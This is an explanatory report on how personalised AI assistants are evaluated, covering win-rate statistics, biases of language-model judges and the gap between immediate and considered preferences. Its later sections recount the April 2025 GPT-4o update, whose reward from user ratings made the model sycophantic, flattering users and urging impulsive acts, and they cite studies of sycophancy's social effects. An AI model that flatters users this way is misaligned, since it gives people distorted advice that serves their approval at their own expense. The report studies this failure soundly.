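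If a user picks model A with probability p, the difference in utility is proportional to the log-odds of p, which equal the infinite sum

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_{k=1}^∞ [ p^k − (1 − p)^k ] / k

p^k is the probability that the user picks A k times in a row, so a tester can estimate the kth term from k votes. The first term is 2p − 1, A's winning margin in an ordinary win rate. Each repeated comparison adds a term, and the error from the missing terms shrinks exponentially for a fixed choice sharpness β.

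The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious approach, which estimates each user's utilities within their permitted range and averages them, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats because its estimates are biased. One of the better methods draws the number of repeats at random for each user and task, and in simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 repeats.

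The number of different users and tasks still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ², as with ordinary sampling error. A tester with a limited budget should therefore collect a few repeats from many people. The number of repeats needed also depends on β. In the earlier example where 70% of users slightly prefer answer A and 30% strongly prefer B, B has the higher average utility. With β = 50, the sum would put A ahead until it included about 190 terms, and no user would answer the same question that many times.

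Ranking models for one person takes much more data. It takes about 100 votes to tell a 60–40 preference from an even split, and all of them must come from that person. With 20 models, 1,000 votes would let each model appear 100 times, giving a standard error of about 5 percentage points in its average win rate.

Systems can reduce this burden by starting from what is known about other users. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, one router started with the population's distribution of tastes. After 40 choices by a user, it closed 58% of the utility gap between a prompt-only router and one that was given the user's tastes. When it had to choose a model before seeing any responses, its win rate against Gemini after the same 40 choices was only 53%. Both results are probably optimistic, since the simulated users came from the same fitted model that the router used to interpret their choices.

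### Choosing what to report

The mean win rate needs the least data, because one comparison from each of many users is enough. The share of users who are better off, meaning those whose own win rate is above 50%, shows how widely the wins are spread. If an assistant wins 60% of comparisons with every user, this share is 100%. If it wins 90% with half of users and 30% with the other half, the mean win rate is still 60%, but the share falls to 50%.

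The share of users who are no better off with a personalised assistant is hard to estimate. If an assistant's true win rate were 60% with every user, and each user judged ten pairs without ties, about 17% of users would by chance prefer the opponent in most of their pairs, and another 20% would split evenly. A tester relying on raw counts would wrongly conclude that more than a third of users were no better off. The tester has to estimate how much win rates vary between users after allowing for chance, which requires several comparisons from each user.

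Win rates for groups of users are a practical compromise between a single average and a separate rate for each user. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised conversation, compares responses that use a profile with responses that don't, and groups users by how they give feedback. Expressive users preferred the profile-based responses 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, but the figure was 43.9% for lenient users, 39.5% for silent users and 38.1% for those who responded lightly. A single average would have hidden that personalisation made the responses worse for three of the five groups.

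The benchmark also estimates that a genuine match with the user accounts for 66% of the profile's effect for expressive users and 34% for silent ones. One possible reason for the poor results is that most assistants shortened their responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most lost the most preference. GPT-5.5 did not systematically shorten its responses and was the only assistant that gained in all five groups, although it ranked sixth for overall response strength. Ranking assistants by general quality can therefore give quite different results from ranking them by how well they use a profile.

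*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that Arena rankings vary much more between languages than between random groups of votes. It therefore makes sense to report win rates separately by language, within the limits described earlier.

The last option is to replace the generic opponent with a personalised one. In the short/long example, if the opponent guesses the user's type correctly with probability q′, independently of the assistant, the win rate becomes

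W = 0.5 + 0.5(q − q′)

An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 70% win rate against a generic opponent but only 55% against one that is right 80% of the time. The second comparison is often more useful, because a developer deciding whether to build an elaborate memory system needs to know how much it improves on a simpler alternative, such as putting a short profile in the prompt.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) reports tests in which three volunteers compared its method with an opponent that received a written persona. With each tie counted as half a win, the method's win rate was 56.3% on 96 single requests and 56.0% on 100 tutoring conversations. Each figure has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so neither test alone rules out an even split. The volunteers judged which response better fitted a stated preference, so the results don't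 show whether someone with that preference would have agreed.

No single figure fully evaluates a personalised assistant, so a developer could report the mean win rate against both a generic opponent and a simple personalised one, the result of swapping users' profiles, and win rates for groups large enough to measure. The share of users who are better off is worth adding only if each user has judged enough pairs.

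### When users bring their own prompts and criteria

All these measures assume a given set of prompts, but people choosing a model for themselves usually test it on their own work. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, known as vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. In their survey of 51 people, nearly all of them technical users, 82% had tested models this way and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging responses, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their workflow.

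Itzhak and colleagues describe vibe-testing as choosing both what to ask and how to judge the answer, and they built an automated version that varies the two separately. A language model rewrote standard programming exercises as a particular kind of user might phrase them. Other language models then compared two assistants' solutions from that user's point of view. If only one solution was correct, it won. Otherwise, the judges weighed qualities such as clarity and tone by their importance to the user. As a control, the researchers also reworded the exercises without personalising them.

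The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model, on 100 exercises:

| User | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first column, every user sees answers to the same prompts, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria. Personalised prompts change the winner for the beginner and the intermediate learner. They also narrow the range of win rates across users, from 1%–91% with the original prompts to 43%–77%. The average over the four users rises from 26% to 58%, so the overall winner changes too.

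Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tends to give concise solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. If an exercise doesn't mention the reader, comparing the models' answers therefore tests which default suits that reader. Once the prompt shows that the reader is a beginner, GPT-5.1 can explain more.

Prompts that reveal what the user wants can hide the benefit of personalisation in a test, because a generic opponent gets the same information. In the short/long example, if every user asked for the length they wanted, a generic assistant could comply and personalisation would add nothing. The simulation by Fradkin and colleagues also suggests that explicit instructions have a large effect. On 100 prompts, a description of the user's tastes gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a predicted win rate of 68% against its own ordinary response, about as good as routing among ten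 models. A test of an assistant's memory should therefore use the prompts people write when they expect the assistant to remember them, which may leave out much of what they would tell an assistant that didn't know them.

The reversals in the vibe-testing study are less certain than their size suggests. The researchers wrote the four user descriptions themselves, and the personalised prompts differed from the originals in length, context and constraints all at once. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons and agreed with the language models' verdicts 89% of the time on the original prompts. Only eight of the 32 used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low, so it is unclear whether people would have picked the same winners.

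## Who decides which response wins

Itzhak and colleagues used language models to simulate the users in their tests, as does much of the research on personalised assistants. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Seventeen used language models as judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Two of the 31 tested a system with its intended users. A published win rate for a personalised assistant is therefore more likely to be based on a language model's predictions of what users would choose than on their actual choices.

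### How a language model plays the user

In the usual procedure, the tester gives the judge a profile of the user, a prompt and two responses, and asks which response this user would prefer. The profile may describe an invented persona or summarise a real person's past chats. To allow for position bias, the tester swaps the two responses and asks again. If the verdicts disagree, the tester records a tie or averages the two.

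Some judges build the user's profile themselves. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) infers a persona from responses the user chose and rejected in the past, turns it into weighted criteria for the current prompt, and scores each response against them. It can also average in scores based on the preferences of similar users.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had the language model GPT-6 Luna play students choosing between a tutor's answers in different teaching styles. The judge saw each pair in both orders and with the labels A and B both ways round, which makes four versions of the question. The researchers sampled four choices per version. If n of the four favour the first style, that version's log-odds are

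log( (n + ½) / (4 − n + ½) )

The researchers averaged the log-odds from the four versions of each comparison and converted the result back into a probability. Suppose the judge picks a proof over a worked example with 90% probability in the two versions where the proof comes first, and with 50% probability in the two where it comes second. The log-odds are log 9 in the first two versions and 0 in the others, so the average is log 3, or a 75% preference for the proof. If the judge instead picked whichever answer came first with 90% probability, the result would be 50%.

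### Position, length and polish

Recent judges are less affected by the order of the responses than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how often verdicts changed when the responses swapped places, minus how often they changed when the identical prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. The problem persists in some models. Across the 21 judges tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

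Asking the judge in both orders cancels a constant lean towards one position but also pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge decides a fifth of comparisons purely by position, a true win rate of 70% will come out as 66%. Some order effects also vary from one comparison to the next. In the tutoring data, the same answer won in all four versions of the question only 54–55% of the time.

Whether a judge appears biased by length depends on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, with a value of 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Gemini favoured the longer answer by 40 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges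 tend to penalise padding. A near-zero correlation across ordinary answers therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignores length, and a given judge may favour either longer or shorter answers.

Formatting may matter more. Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. Four of five judges chose markdown in 73–97% of a 30-pair sample, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The human figure is rough, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

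An answer's tone can also change the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs with a better and a worse answer and had a language model rewrite the better one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A typical one picked the better answer 99% of the time before the rewrite and 42% afterwards. The 2026 language models were vulnerable to the same change. Some of these changed verdicts may be sound, because the better answer was better only in clarity, which an emotional rewrite could spoil. Still, a judge that marks down emotional language poorly represents a user who wants warmth.

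Soumik tested several corrections on 400 comparisons that people had already judged. The most successful one had the judge reason step by step and score five criteria, with the responses shown in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be chance. One of the five criteria is completeness, which a user who wants a brief answer may not value. A correction that brings a judge closer to the average rater can therefore make it worse at simulating a particular user. APM's random preferences cancel a judge's biases without this drawback, but only for invented users.

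Raw agreement also flatters a judge, because two raters who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of comparisons on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human votes on MT-Bench 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Ties probably explain part of that gap, since the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

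### Comparing simulated judges with people

A judge that agrees with human votes in general may still fail to predict what one user wants. Balepur and colleagues tested this with MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a researcher's profile from papers they select, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. In automated tests, judges that saw a synthetic user's profile chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked both kinds about equally.

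In the main study, Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers, who were satisfied with 73% of the assistant's outputs. The team then asked four language models to predict which outputs the researchers had disliked. Each disliked output was matched with two that the same person had liked, so a model that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. No model did significantly better than that, even with six examples and the same context as the user.

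Two-thirds accuracy is a demanding benchmark. A judge that flagged 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would also be right two-thirds of the time, even though its predictions would contain information about the user. The result is strong evidence that these judges can't replace users on this task, but weaker evidence that their predictions contain no information about users. Choosing between two responses may also be easier than predicting satisfaction with one.

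*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared language-model judges with people. Three trained annotators compared generic responses with ones tailored to facts about users, which were drawn from real conversations. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, and every language-model judge gave higher ratings than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. The annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.325.

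An average of several people's ratings is easier to predict than one person's, so the best judge may not be as good as a person even if it seems to be. If the human ratings are averages of three annotators' ratings, a fourth annotator would probably reach about 0.44. None of the annotators was the user, so some of their disagreement may reflect their own tastes, and the user might have sided with the judge.

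One cause of the inflated ratings is visible personalisation, such as a reply that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight judges rewarded such phrases, while the phrases barely affected the annotators' judgments. Among the five models, those that used these phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges. A developer who uses the same model to write and to judge may therefore be measuring a tendency of that model.

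*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) reports an even worse result for a judge given a persona. Qwen3-4B, a small model, ran a knockout tournament among 30 candidate headlines to find the one that best suited a particular writer. Its choices between pairs were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. But a choice counted as right if it had the higher ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases a headline shares with the one the writer actually wrote. An excellent headline in different words scores badly, even if the writer would prefer it to their own.

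A larger model's ratings correlated only weakly with ROUGE (0.099). Yet the model ranked the writer's own headline in the top five 34.7% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. The experiment is good evidence that these judges can't predict word overlap, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict a user's choice between two answers.

The tutoring study is more favourable. Two of its authors read the same student profiles as the judge and chose between the same answers in 204 comparisons. The judge agreed with one author 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. When the authors agreed, the judge picked their answer in 119 of 142 comparisons. The judge was therefore about as good as a careful reader at guessing what a described student would like. However,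 the students were invented, so nobody could check these guesses against the students' own preferences.

A second judge agreed with the first on 81.4% of these comparisons, more often than the two authors agreed with each other. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because language models can share the same errors. When Zhang, Liu and August asked which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt, five models had an average kappa of 0.60 with one another but only 0.30 with people. The models labeled 40–60% of the facts relevant, and the people about 20%. A majority vote among such models would not correct that error.

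### The case for simulated judges

Simulated judges are far cheaper than people. A thousand verdicts from the 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests cost between $0.31 and $7.28, and a thousand from typed decision models cost between $0.02 and $0.20. Balepur and colleagues paid 21 researchers $30–40 an hour for 90-minute interviews that produced 1,044 judgements, or about $1 per judgement.

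Simulated users let a developer repeat a test with the same users whenever the assistant changes. On a set of everyday questions, the 2026 language models gave the same verdict 91–98% of the time when they saw a prompt twice. This consistency helps detect small changes, but it does not make the verdicts correct. Norman and colleagues found two judges that repeated nearly all their verdicts and still strongly favoured one position.

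Testers can also simulate users they can't easily recruit, such as patients with a rare illness, or shouldn't experiment on, such as people in a crisis. But they have the fewest real choices from these users to check the simulation against.

A developer might therefore sensibly use simulated judges to discard weak designs before paying for a study with people. Balepur and colleagues recommend something similar, calling automated tests a necessary but insufficient check.

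### Checking a judge against the actual user

A tester could validate a judge by having users choose between responses written for them, then asking the judge to predict each choice from the user's profile. The user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* carried out the first step, collecting users' choices between responses shown in random order. Participants' comments supported the broad dimensions of preference that the researchers had assumed, such as how much control the user keeps, but knowing these dimensions was not enough to tell what each participant wanted.

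A judge's overall rate of agreement with users is not enough to validate it, because its errors may favour one side. Suppose users prefer the personalised response half the time. The judge agrees with them in 90% of those cases, but in only 70% of the cases where they prefer the generic response. Overall agreement is 80%, yet the judge's choices give the personalised assistant a 60% win rate instead of the true 50%. Researchers validating a judge should therefore report its agreement rate separately for each type of case.

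Having users judge some pairs twice would also help, because how often they agree with themselves indicates how well any judge could predict their choices. Swapping users' profiles, as in tests of the assistant itself, would show whether the judge's predictions depend on the profiles.

A tester can then use the checked comparisons to correct the win rate from the rest:

corrected W = W_judge(all) − [ W_judge(checked) − W_users(checked) ]

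For example, a judge might report a 64% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. On 400 that users also judged, the judge's win rate is 63% and the users' is 55%, so subtracting the 8-point gap gives a corrected win rate of 56%. The correction removes the bias if the 400 are a random sample, but it may not add precision. If the judge and the users agree 74% of the time, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the users' 400 verdicts alone, so the judge's other 9,600 verdicts have added no precision. With 90% agreement, the error would fall to about 1.6 points. Weighting the two sources more carefully would reduce the error somewhat in both cases, but an inaccurate judge can't replace many users.

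### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A judge that perfectly predicted every user's choice would still favour a bad model if users preferred it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

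The update made several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased sycophancy because they can favour agreeable responses.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users. Such trials track ratings, side-by-side choices between responses, and usage. The results suggested that these users liked the model. Most automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

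OpenAI published no win rates from the trial, so the case doesn't show how strongly users preferred the new model or how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But the favourable results came from real users, so more realistic simulated users would not have prevented the mistake. Someone who enjoys agreement may well choose the agreeable response, and that choice counts as a win even if the response encourages a bad decision.

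OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. It later said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when trials with users went well. A choice of personalities would help people who want different tones, but it would not protect someone who chose a flattering one and was worse off for it.

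### Immediate and considered preferences

People may judge a response differently once they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychology and behavioural economics to explain why. Quick judgements tend to rely on easily noticed features, such as fluency, while later ones can consider consequences, missed alternatives and longer-term goals. For example, a user can see immediately that a plan for a difficult conversation with their manager reads well, but has to have the conversation to find out whether the plan was good.

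A win rate can reverse if a modest number of users change their minds. For example, 70% of users might choose response A at first and 30% response B. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second have switched a month later, only 45% of users now prefer A.

Some effects take weeks to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports, from research that included 12 sessions over three weeks, that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. In a separate study, participants ranked sycophantic, neutral and challenging models after seeking advice from each for three conversational turns. Such a short test reasonably measures which style appeals to people, but it ends long before they could notice any effect on their friendships.

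Waiting longer before asking raises a different problem, because using an assistant can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) found in two experiments that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have been temporary. The researchers therefore designed a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

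A preference expressed after a month of use isn't automatically more trustworthy than an immediate one. The user has learned more about the assistant, but may also have come to depend on it. Someone who wanted comfort on a bad evening and got it was not necessarily wrong to prefer that response, even if they would choose differently later. In some fields, a tester can measure results directly. Puech and colleagues note that the teaching style students prefer may not be the one that helps them learn, and a tutor's developer could check this with an exam, but there is no equivalent exam for emotional support.

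Testers can use random assignment to find out whether using an assistant changes people's preferences. They could randomly give half of users one assistant for a month and half the other, then let everyone try both and choose. If 70% of each group preferred the assistant they already had, each assistant's overall win rate would be 50%, but testing only one group would have shown a 70% win rate for that group's assistant.
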